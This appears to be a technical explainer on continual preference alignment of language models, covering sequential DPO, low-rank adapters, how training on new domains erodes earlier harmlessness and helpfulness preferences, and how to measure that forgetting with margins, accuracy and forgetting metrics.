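# Continual preference alignment of language models: how training on new domains erodes earlier alignment, and how to prevent it

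## Preference training in stages, low-rank adapters and forgetting

Continual preference alignment means training a language model on human preferences in several stages, each with new data, while trying to preserve what the earlier stages taught. Developers use it after pretraining, when the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions, to influence which of many possible answers it gives, such as the safer one, the more helpful one, or the one that fits a company's rules. Because every stage changes the same network, training on new preferences can unintentionally weaken older ones.

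Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) give a small, clean example in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on up to 9,000 comparisons in which the better answer was the less harmful one, then on up to 9,000 comparisons about helpfulness. Both sets came from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF collection. The second set has no harmlessness comparisons, so the training curves from that stage can't show whether the model still prefers safer answers, and a developer has to test this separately. Bhandari and colleagues tested it on 1,000 held-out harmlessness pairs. The model's average lead for the safer answer, relative to the original model, fell from 0.925 after the first stage to 0.707 after the second, about three quarters of its earlier value.

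Developers can pool all the comparisons and train once only while they still have all the data and can afford the run. *COPR* (2024), a proposal for learning preferences continually, cites both limits as reasons against retraining. New goals also tend to arrive late, since teams gather preference data for different goals under different annotation rules. And post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant, has become a long series of steps. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the open recipe Tülu 3 as instruction tuning on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then a small round of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. By his account, leading models now go through many such rounds. Some laboratories instead do part of the work in parallel, training specialist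 models and distilling them into a single one (nine specialists for Kimi K3).

### From comparisons to the DPO loss

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ with two answers, of which an annotator marks one as preferred (the chosen answer, $y_w$) and the other as not (the rejected answer, $y_l$). A pair carries no score. To get scores out of pairs, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which each answer has a hidden reward $R(x,y)$ and the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

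$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers to prompts so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT, the recipe on which early chat models built, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage.

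A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it has seen, and a language model free to chase the score will soon drift elsewhere. The objective of the last step therefore includes a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

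Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, $D$ is the set of prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The constant $\beta$ (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference, so a larger beta keeps the model closer to it.

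Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to reach the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy (the reinforcement learning word for a model seen as a rule for choosing answers) is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied up or down according to its reward. The term $Z(x)$ is the sum of the multiplied values over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the solution because the objective equals $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only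 when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first over the second by $e$, about 2.7, when beta is 0.1, but by only about 1.4 when beta is 0.3.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it runs over every text the model could write. But the formula also works backwards, from the policy to the reward:

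$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a statement about preferences in terms of two language models and nothing else. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, choose its parameters $\theta$ so as to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

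$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right], \qquad L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

The average is over the preference pairs. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the reward margin $m$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers in a pair. The values 0.925 and 0.707 in the opening example are average reward margins.

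### One pair, worked through

Beta here is 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so values around −40 are ordinary for a short passage.

| | Reference model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −40 | −37 | +3 |
| Rejected answer | −38 | −41 | −3 |
| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | −2 | +4 | +6 |

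Under the reference model, the chosen answer was only about 14 percent as likely as the rejected one. After training, it is about 55 times as likely. The gap in log-probability has grown by 6, so the reward margin is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

Before training, the model and its reference are the same, so the margin is zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or 0.693. At a margin of 0.6 it has come down to about 0.44. The gradient shrinks along with it. For a single pair the gradient of the loss is

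$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

so each step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, with a weight $\sigma(-m)$ that falls from 0.5 to about 0.35 in this example. A pair that the model already orders well pulls less on the parameters than one it still gets wrong.

The loss depends only on the gap. If the trained model had given −42 to the chosen answer and −46 to the rejected one, both answers would have become less likely than under the reference, and the margin would still be 0.6. Lambert describes this drop in both probabilities as a common outcome of DPO. The lost probability moves to other answers, possibly ones that appear in no pair, and he notes that the practical effect is not well known.

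Sources also disagree somewhat about how firmly beta keeps the model close to the reference. Lambert treats beta as fixing the distance from the reference, which is true of the ideal solution. *COPR* objects that the loss keeps falling as the gap widens without limit. That objection seems right for a finite set of pairs with one label each, because no finite margin brings the loss to zero. How far the model moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as beta. This also makes margins from runs with different settings hard to compare. Bhandari and colleagues used a beta of 0.3, at which an average margin of 0.925 means that the gap had grown by about 3.1.

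### What a second stage does to the formula

In sequential DPO each stage starts from the model that the last stage produced, and in the usual set-up that model also becomes the new reference. *COPR* puts this into the formula for the best policy by writing $\pi_{t-1}$, the policy after the previous stage, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stood. Apply the formula twice, with the same beta and with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two stages, and the result is

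$$\pi_2^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_1(x,y)+R_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. The two rewards add up. On paper, then, the second stage does not erase the first. It adds a further consideration.

Actual training differs from this because the second stage has data on $R_2$ only for its own prompts, and its penalty for drifting is also averaged over only those prompts. The second stage's loss therefore has no reward or penalty term for a harmlessness prompt from the first stage, and any change in the model's answer to that prompt is a side effect of training on the new prompts.

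### Low-rank adapters

Many of these experiments do not change the model's own weights. They use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised to make fine-tuning cheaper. The layers of a language model consist largely of weight matrices. Take one such matrix $W$, which turns an input vector $x$ (here a list of numbers inside the network, no longer the prompt) into an output $Wx$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds a second, trainable path beside it:

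$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has $d_{\mathrm{out}}$ rows and $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ columns, then $B$ is $d_{\mathrm{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d_{\mathrm{in}}$, where the rank $r$ is small. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so the adapted layer behaves like a single matrix $W + BA$. Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, which makes $BA$ zero and leaves the model unchanged at the first step. They also multiply $BAx$ by a constant, $\alpha/r$, mostly to avoid retuning the learning rate when the rank changes.

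*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the parameter count of a rank-$r$ adapter as $r(d_{\mathrm{in}}+d_{\mathrm{out}})$ and mentions a dimension of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical values. A square matrix of that size has 16,777,216 weights, and its adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, or one for every 256 weights. Bhandari and colleagues put adapters of rank 32 on seven matrices in every layer and trained 83,886,080 parameters, about 1 percent of the model.

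Freezing the base gives the knowledge in $W$ some protection against forgetting, since a developer can always remove the adapter. But what the model learned in the first stage of preference training is stored in the adapter, $BA$. When the second stage resumes training on the same adapter, the layer changes from $W + B_1A_1$ to $W + B_2A_2$, and $B_1A_1$ is lost unless the developer kept a copy. Bhandari and colleagues trained this way, with one adapter on a frozen base, and the harmlessness margin still fell.

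A single gradient step on a new prompt can damage an old preference. Suppose the new prompt gives the layer the input vector $x_{\mathrm{new}}$ and an old prompt gives it $x_{\mathrm{old}}$. The step adds a multiple of $x_{\mathrm{new}}$ to each row of $A$, which shifts the layer's output for $x_{\mathrm{old}}$ in proportion to the dot product of the two vectors. The step also changes $B$, which shifts that output in proportion to the dot product of $Ax_{\mathrm{new}}$ and $Ax_{\mathrm{old}}$. These two vectors have only $r$ entries each, which leaves little room for them to be nearly orthogonal. The shift may help or harm the old preference, and freezing $W$ does not determine which.

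Keeping one adapter per stage avoids the overwriting and takes little storage. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, against 35 terabytes as full copies. Switching tasks means subtracting $BA$ from the merged weights and adding another product $B'A'$. But someone has to know which adapter a request needs, and a request for medical advice may well need the harmlessness and helpfulness adapters together.

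### Three ways in which a new domain can differ

Here, a domain is a set of preference data with its own prompts, its own criterion for a good answer, or both. Whether a lower score on the old domain counts as a fault depends on what changed between the domains.

In the mildest case, only the prompts are new. For example, a developer who has trained a model to prefer accurate answers to medical questions adds comparisons of answers to legal questions, again judged by accuracy. The new preferences do not contradict the old ones, and the goal is for the model to do well in both domains.

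The criterion can also change, whether or not the prompts do. The public dataset HelpSteer2 rates answers from 0 to 4 on several attributes, including verbosity and coherence. Bhandari and colleagues used these two attributes to build separate sets of pairs, one preferring the more detailed answer and the other the better organised one. PKU-SafeRLHF labels its answer pairs for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The two labels on a pair could in principle disagree, since a thorough reply to a dangerous question may be both more helpful and more harmful. The developer wants a model that respects both judgements and has to decide which should take priority when they conflict.

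A verdict is reversed when the prompt, the two answers and the question to the annotator stay the same, but the developer now wants the other answer. For example, a clinic that used to prefer its assistant to refuse questions about dosage might change its policy and prefer it to answer them. This is the only case in which the purpose of the training is to give up the old preference, so successful training will look like a loss on a test that still counts the old labels as correct. In the formula for two stages, if $R_2$ is exactly the opposite of $R_1$, the sum is zero and the best policy is the original model, with neither the old preference nor the new one. For the new verdict to prevail in the ideal solution, the second reward has to be stronger than the first, or the developer has to use the original model as the reference in the second stage.

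Real datasets mix these changes. The two halves of HH-RLHF, for example, differ in both prompts and criterion. Bhandari and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of the prompts overlap and that no pair appears with its labels flipped. They looked only for exact matches, so they would have missed a conflict between two paraphrases of the same request. Still, as far as the labels show, learning the helpfulness data did not require the harmlessness margin to fall.

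### Forgetting, and the price of avoiding it

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier learning caused by later training, but papers differ on how large the loss must be. Bhandari and colleagues call their harmlessness result partial rather than catastrophic forgetting, because the model still did better on the old pairs than the original model had. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) sets no threshold. It defines catastrophic forgetting as the model's average score on a set of general benchmarks before alignment minus its average afterwards, so even a drop from 0.70 to 0.69 counts.

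That definition also concerns the loss of general abilities the model had before any preference training, which the benchmarks test, rather than the loss of earlier preferences. A model can keep all of those abilities and still lose its preference for the safer answer, or the other way round. When preference training happens in stages, the loss of earlier preferences matters first. *COPR* warns that a model that forgets old preferences loses the constraints they placed on it and may produce harmful output.

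Continual preference training has to teach a model new preferences while preserving what it learned earlier. The continual learning literature calls the capacity to learn new abilities plasticity, and the preservation of abilities that a training stage does not target stability. Setting the learning rate to zero would prevent forgetting, but the model would also learn nothing new. *COPR* expresses the compromise as a sum over all stages so far, in which each term is the KL divergence between the current model and the best policy for that stage, on that stage's prompts. A model that made this sum small would have learned the latest domain and kept the others. However, computing the sum requires the prompts from every earlier domain, which developers often no longer have by the later stages.

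Raising beta or stopping early increases stability but reduces plasticity, and an average score can hide this trade-off. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), who define the two terms this way in *Thomson*, gave the open model Qwen3.5-397B several kinds of further training for legal, tax and journalistic work, updating all the weights without adapters. They report that they almost completely eliminated forgetting, and in their own evaluation the overall average rose from 73.0 to 78.5. In the same evaluation, however, the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, and the score for robustness, one of the safety measures, fell from 66.7 to 60.3.

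## Measuring whether earlier preferences were kept

To test how a later stage changed an earlier preference, a developer needs pairs that no stage has trained on, so these have to be set aside before training starts. Bhandari and colleagues held back between 422 and 1,000 pairs per domain. Pairs that share a prompt should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, or the test will partly measure memory of the prompt.

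The developer then scores every model in the sequence on every domain, including those it has not yet been trained on. With two domains and both training orders, that makes five models (the original, two after one stage, two after both) and ten scores. The scores on untrained domains matter because a stage can lower the model's performance on a domain before training on that domain begins. When Bhandari and colleagues trained on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, the average helpfulness margin fell to −0.508, so the helpfulness stage that followed started from a negative margin. Testing both orders is also worthwhile because, in the same dataset, the earlier domain lost more than twice as much in one order as in the other.

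### Margins and accuracy against a fixed reference

Write $g_i^{(t)}$ for the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected answer of pair $i$, under the model after stage $t$:

$$g_i^{(t)} = \log\pi_t(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_t(y_l\mid x)$$

With the original model (stage 0) as the fixed reference, the reward margin is

$$m_i^{(t)} = \beta\,\big[g_i^{(t)} - g_i^{(0)}\big]$$

and relative preference accuracy is the share of the $n$ test pairs with a positive margin, with ties counting half:

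$$\mathrm{Acc}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[m_i^{(t)}>0\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\big[m_i^{(t)}=0\big]\Big)$$

The original model scores 50 percent by construction, since all its margins are zero.

Both measures track change since the original model, so neither shows which answer is now more likely under the model. If training moves a gap from −2 to −1, the pair counts as correct although the rejected answer is still more likely. A pair whose gap shrinks from 10 to 8 counts as wrong, even though the chosen answer is still much more likely. The sign of $g$ shows which answer is more likely.

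The reference has to stay the same throughout the evaluation. The margins in a training log won't do, because they start again from zero whenever a new stage resets the training reference. The harmlessness margins of 0.925 and 0.707 in the opening example are both measured against the original model. Measured against the stage-1 model, the second value becomes

$$\beta\,\big[g^{(2)}-g^{(1)}\big] = m^{(2)} - m^{(1)} = 0.707 - 0.925 = -0.218$$

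Both numbers are correct, but a reader who saw only the −0.218 and didn't know the reference might conclude that the model was less inclined towards safe answers than before any preference training, when it had kept most of the gain. A moving reference can also make a loss look too small. If five stages each take 0.1 off a margin of 0.5, the margin falls to zero, but each stage's figure shows a loss of only 0.1.

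Accuracy against one reference model can't be converted to accuracy against another by subtraction. Harmlessness accuracy against the original model fell from 67.0 to 61.4 percent, but these two figures don't determine accuracy against the stage-1 model, which would be the share of pairs whose gap grew during the second stage. If every positive margin shrank a little and none reached zero, accuracy against the original model would not change, while accuracy against the stage-1 model could be close to zero.

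### A run in which margin and accuracy disagree

Bhandari and colleagues also trained a model on the helpfulness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF and then on its harmlessness labels. During the second stage, the average helpfulness margin nearly doubled, from 0.622 to 1.230, but relative accuracy on the same 1,000 helpfulness pairs fell from 67.3 to 57.4 percent. This means that about 100 fewer pairs were above the original model's level after the second stage than before it.

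Ten invented pairs show how this can happen:

| Number of pairs | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +7.5 |
| 4 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| 1 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Average margin | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Relative accuracy | 70% | 60% |

Eight of the ten pairs lost ground, and two large gains outweigh them all in the average.

Bhandari and colleagues treat accuracy as the clearer evidence in this run because it and the average margin moved in opposite directions, but that alone doesn't show which measure to believe. A better reason is that a few pairs with extreme margins can shift the average margin substantially, whereas every pair counts equally toward accuracy. But accuracy treats margins of 0.01 and 10 alike, so small shifts among pairs near zero can change it considerably. The median margin and the share of pairs whose margin fell would make such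 cases much easier to interpret, and both can be calculated from numbers the evaluation has already computed.

### Following single pairs

For their pair-level analysis Bhandari and colleagues used another quantity, the length-normalised pair margin. It divides each answer's log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer, written $|y|$, and uses no reference model:

$$\bar g_i^{(t)} = \frac{\log\pi_t(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}, \qquad \Delta_i = \bar g_i^{(1)} - \bar g_i^{(2)}$$

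A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank in the second stage. Leaving out the reference does not change $\Delta_i$, since a fixed reference would cancel in the subtraction, but dividing by length can reverse its sign. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100, and the rejected one has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −30. If the second stage lowers these log-probabilities to −105 and −34, the summed gap falls from −70 to −71, but the per-token gap rises from 0.50 to 0.65.

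Something like this seems to have happened on HelpSteer2, in the run that taught detail first and coherence second. The reward margin for detail fell, and its accuracy fell by 6 points. Yet 60.9 percent of the same pairs gained by the length-normalised measure. (The paper's appendix describes per-token averages for evaluation in general, while its formula for the reward margin uses whole sequences. The size of the reported margins fits only the formula. In one PKU-SafeRLHF run the reward margin rose by 2.859 and the per-token margin by 0.080, which at a beta of 0.3 would have added only 0.024.)

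An average of the $\Delta_i$ has the same weakness as an average margin, so Bhandari and colleagues sorted the test pairs by their margin after the first stage, split them into four equal groups and averaged the change in each. In the HH-RLHF run that taught helpfulness first and harmlessness second, the average loss over all 1,000 helpfulness pairs was 0.042. The average losses in the four groups, from lowest earlier margin to highest, were 0.000, 0.044, 0.030 and 0.093. More than half of the total loss therefore came from the quarter of the pairs that the model had ordered most confidently.

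Grouping pairs by their earlier margin can produce regression to the mean, because that margin is also used to calculate the change. Some pairs reach the top group partly by chance in that training run, and their margins will tend to fall in the next stage, whatever data it uses. This can't fully explain the results, because on UltraFeedback the top quarter gained the most. Sorting the pairs by the original model's margin, or by the stage-1 margin from a run with another random seed, would avoid the problem. Bhandari and colleagues list only one seed.

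Quartiles can also miss hidden losses. In the PKU-SafeRLHF run whose accuracy fell by 9.9 points, three of the four quartiles gained slightly and one stayed level. The quartiles use per-token margins while the accuracy uses whole sequences, so the quartiles don't show how that fall was distributed.

Harmon and colleagues argued for sample-level measurement in *Mapping post-training forgetting in language models at scale* (2025), which deals with knowledge rather than preferences. A benchmark average stays the same if a model forgets ten answers and learns ten others, so their method records whether the answer to each question went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Bhandari and colleagues report that this work often found moderate forgetting after post-training, with the amount depending on the task and the evaluation method. On a multiple-choice test, a model that guesses at random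 on 100 questions with four options, once before and once after training, will appear to forget about 19 answers and learn about 19 others, so the raw counts need a correction for chance. Preference pairs have no such guessing rate, but a preference can weaken a great deal before the order of the two answers flips, so the pair-level analysis tracks a margin instead of only counting flips.

### One number for a whole sequence

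Studies that score generated answers need a summary of how those scores change. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the score on domain $j$ after stage $k$. For two domains, the score forgetting ratio (SFR) is

$$\mathrm{SFR} = a_{1,1} - a_{2,1}$$

which, despite the name, is a difference. A positive value is a loss and a negative one a gain. Qi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Online DPO*, adopted it from CPPO, an earlier method for continual reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one of their runs with plain DPO, the average score on the first domain went from 5.750 to 5.773, so the SFR was −0.023. The scores came from a reward model, whose scale is arbitrary, so an SFR of 0.1 under one scoring model and 0.1 under another need not be the same loss.

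The same experiment shows why the two scores should be subtracted within each training run. Over five trials, their reported spreads were 0.124 and 0.132. If the scores varied independently, their difference would have a spread of about 0.18, and a change of 0.023 would be hard to distinguish from that variation. The reported spread of the SFR was only 0.012, presumably because trials with a high first score also had a high second score.

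With more than two domains, a study can average the changes. Backward transfer compares each earlier domain's current score with its score right after its own stage. The forgetting measure compares it with the best score at any earlier point:

$$\mathrm{BWT}_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\big(a_{k,j}-a_{j,j}\big), \qquad \mathrm{FM}_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{i<k}a_{i,j}-a_{k,j}\Big)$$

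A loss makes backward transfer negative and the forgetting measure positive. With two domains, the forgetting measure equals the SFR, and backward transfer is its negative. With three or more, the two measures can differ in size. In one task order tested in *COPR*, backward transfer was −0.006 while the forgetting measure was 0.030, on a scale from 0 to 1. This happens when a domain's score rises during a later stage and then drops back, because backward transfer does not include the peak.

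Two more averages measure overall quality. The first is the mean score over all domains after the last stage, which *COPR* calls "average accuracy" and *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls "Last". The second takes the mean score over the domains trained on so far at each stage, then averages those means over all stages. *COPR* calls this "average incremental accuracy" and *LifeAlign* calls it "average performance". It gives a lot of weight to the first domain, about 61 percent with three domains. When the *COPR* experiments put movie reviews first, which have low scores, this second average dropped from 0.842 to 0.746, although the average after the last stage was slightly better than in the default order.

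A measure of forgetting is hard to interpret without the final scores. In Li and colleagues' comparison of eight methods, L2P, which learns a pool of prompts, had a backward transfer of +1.85 points averaged over three ways of scoring, but it also had the lowest final score.

### Scoring fixed answers and judging generated ones

Margins and relative accuracy are computed on existing pairs of answers, so measuring them takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and doesn't require the model to write harmful text. But the model may never write either answer in a pair, and these measures don't show what it writes instead. To find out what users will receive, a developer has to let the model write its own answers and then judge them, and each way of judging misses different problems.

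A reward model scores every answer and takes little compute to run. Qi and colleagues trained theirs, based on the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-J, on the whole preference dataset from which they also drew their training domains. Any bias in that dataset, such as one towards longer summaries, would therefore raise the score without making the summaries better. *COPR* scores movie-review continuations with a 70-million-parameter sentiment classifier, which can detect whether a continuation is positive but not whether it makes sense.

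ROUGE and BLEU measure how many words and word sequences an answer shares with a reference text. They penalise good answers that are worded differently, and their scores may barely change when a single "not" reverses the meaning. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, after DPO on the first domain, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) had a ROUGE score of 0.228, about twice the 0.110 of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). But the reward model judged the two almost equal in quality, with Llama 3 slightly ahead.

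A strong language model can judge content as well as wording. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the prompt, the answer and a reference answer, and had it score the answer from 1 to 10. The forgetting measured this way differed sharply from that measured by ROUGE-L, which is based on word overlap. For plain replay, backward transfer was −0.42 points by ROUGE-L and −6.66 by DeepSeek-V3. The two measures also ranked methods differently on harmlessness prompts at the end of training. Fine-tuning without any protection scored below replay by ROUGE-L (11.74 against 23.35) but slightly above it by DeepSeek-V3 (50.23 against 47.88).

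Model judges also make errors. In an example from *COPR*, GPT-4 gave the same answer about the emperor Nero an average of 3.75 out of 5 when it came second of two answers and 4.25 when it came first. Averaging over both orders, as *COPR* does, reduces this effect but doesn't help when the judge overlooks a mistake. For example, GPT-4 gave 4.75 out of 5 to a review that wrongly described James Joyce's "The Dead" as a two-paragraph story about a woman whose son has died.

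Human judges could check GPT-4's scores, provided they work independently. *COPR* reports that people and GPT-4 broadly agreed, but it also states that the human evaluation was "modified based on the results of the GPT-4 assessment", so the agreement is weak evidence that the GPT-4 scores are right.

### What three common test sets can show

The CPPO test, as Qi and colleagues describe and reuse it, stays within one task. It splits human comparisons of Reddit post summaries by topic, with posts about relationships as the first domain and the other 28 categories as the second. Because the idea of a good summary stays the same, the test is a fair measure of whether a preference carries over to new topics, but not of whether one kind of preference displaces another. It may also produce little forgetting. Qi and colleagues ran nine methods in four configurations, and in every case, including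 plain DPO, the score on relationship posts was higher after the second stage than before it. Differences in SFR on this test therefore reflect how much each model gained from related data.

The *COPR* benchmark, TIL-HF, changes both the preference criteria and the task between domains. Its domains are single-turn questions from HH-RLHF (35,200 training examples), summaries of Reddit posts (14,800) and positive continuations of IMDB film reviews (24,900), each with its own scoring model and 1,000 test prompts. The summary and review prompts include an instruction that names the task, which should make it easier for a model to keep the behaviours apart than if two criteria applied to the same request. Because TIL-HF treats helpfulness and harmlessness as one domain with one score, it can't show whether a model has become more helpful at the expense of safety.

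Li and colleagues keep those two apart. They train on six datasets in sequence: Capybara-Preferences for instruction following, HC3 for human-quality answers, the harmless and helpful parts of HH-RLHF, Safe-RLHF, and TruthfulQA for factual truth. They also tried the reverse order and one random order. This is the broadest of the three tests, but its results are harder to interpret for two reasons. Safety comes up in both the third and fifth stages, so the fifth can repair damage from the helpfulness stage between them, and the final score won't reveal it. Each stage also runs supervised fine-tuning before DPO, at a learning rate 20 times higher, so forgetting between stages may come from imitating new answers rather than from the preference training. Separating the two would require a test after each half of the stage.

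## What is lost when DPO moves from one domain to the next

In the ideal case, a second stage of DPO takes away nothing that the first one taught, provided that it uses the first stage's model as its reference. The two rewards then add up, as the formula for two stages showed. If the stages use different constants, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, each reward is divided by its own:

$$\pi_2^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_1(x,y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{R_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}\Big)$$

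A smaller $\beta_2$ gives the second domain more weight. The order of the stages makes no difference, because a sum is the same in either order.

If the original model stays the reference in the second stage, the first reward disappears:

$$\pi_2^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}\Big)$$

This is true even if training starts from the stage-1 weights, because the ideal solution depends on the reference model and not on the starting point.

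Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equal probability, beta is 0.3 in both stages, and the first reward is 0.6 higher for A than for B. After stage 1, the odds are $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1, for A. If the second reward is 0.3 higher for B, the odds after stage 2 are 2.7 to 1 for A when the stage-1 model is the reference, but 2.7 to 1 for B when the original model is. If the second reward is the same for both answers, the odds stay at 7.4 to 1 with the stage-1 reference and return to even with the original reference.

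### Choosing the training reference

A developer who wants to keep both preferences should therefore use the previous model as the reference, while one who wants to replace an old preference has a reason to use the original model. *φ-DPO* (2026), a method for models that handle images as well as text, uses the previous model and argues that penalizing movement away from it keeps the new model from drifting away from earlier tasks.

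That argument is too strong, because the loss has no term for old prompts with either reference model. The model's behavior on those prompts depends on its weights at the start of the stage and on how training on the new prompts changes those weights, which all prompts share. The model doesn't reach the ideal solution on the new prompts either, because training stops after a few thousand pairs with one label each. Some variants of DPO, such as SimPO, have no reference model, so only the starting weights preserve what the model learned in the first stage.

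The reference also determines how strongly each pair affects the parameters, since a pair's weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-m)$, depends on its margin. When the previous model is the reference, every margin starts at zero and every weight at 0.5. When the original model is the reference, the margins start at the values left by the first stage. In the HH-RLHF run that taught harmlessness first, the average helpfulness margin after that stage was −0.508, and a pair with this margin would start with a weight of 0.62. In another of Bhandari and colleagues' runs, training on instruction following had already raised the average honesty margin to 7.471. A pair with that margin would have a weight of about 0.0006, so the honesty stage would have had almost no effect on the parameters.

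With the previous model as reference, the honesty stage starts afresh on all these pairs. If two stages have the same reward $R$, the sum in the exponent is $2R/\beta$, the same as for a single stage with half the $\beta$. A developer who trains on several similar domains and resets the reference each time therefore holds the model less tightly to the original with each stage, even though $\beta$ stays the same.

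### Four pairs of domains, each in both orders

Bhandari and colleagues ran the most complete test so far of plain sequential DPO. They always used the previous model as the training reference, so their results can't show which reference works better. They do show what a real model loses with this reference, which in theory should prevent any loss.

The experiments also used instruction following and honesty as a pair of domains, in addition to the pairs already described from HH-RLHF, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF. The data for this pair came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model-written answers rated on several qualities. Each stage made one pass over its data, with a learning rate of 0.00005. The table shows performance on the first domain trained, relative to the original model.

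| Dataset | Order of training | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 | Accuracy after stages 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0%, 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1%, 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | 86.1%, 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence, verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | 66.0%, 57.0% |
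| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmlessness, helpfulness | 14.071 | 16.930 | 95.6%, 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.622 | 1.230 | 67.3%, 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | instruction following, honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | 85.1%, 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | honesty, instruction following | 5.331 | 13.114 | 82.4%, 84.1% |

The clearest losses are in HH-RLHF. Training on helpfulness after harmlessness reduced the harmlessness margin by 23.6 percent, and the reverse order reduced the helpfulness margin by 68.8 percent. In both orders, the earlier preference stayed above the original model's level. Training on the first domain also hurt performance on the second. Harmlessness training cut helpfulness accuracy from 50 to 38.1 percent, and later helpfulness training raised it only to 57.8 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for a model trained on helpfulness from the start.

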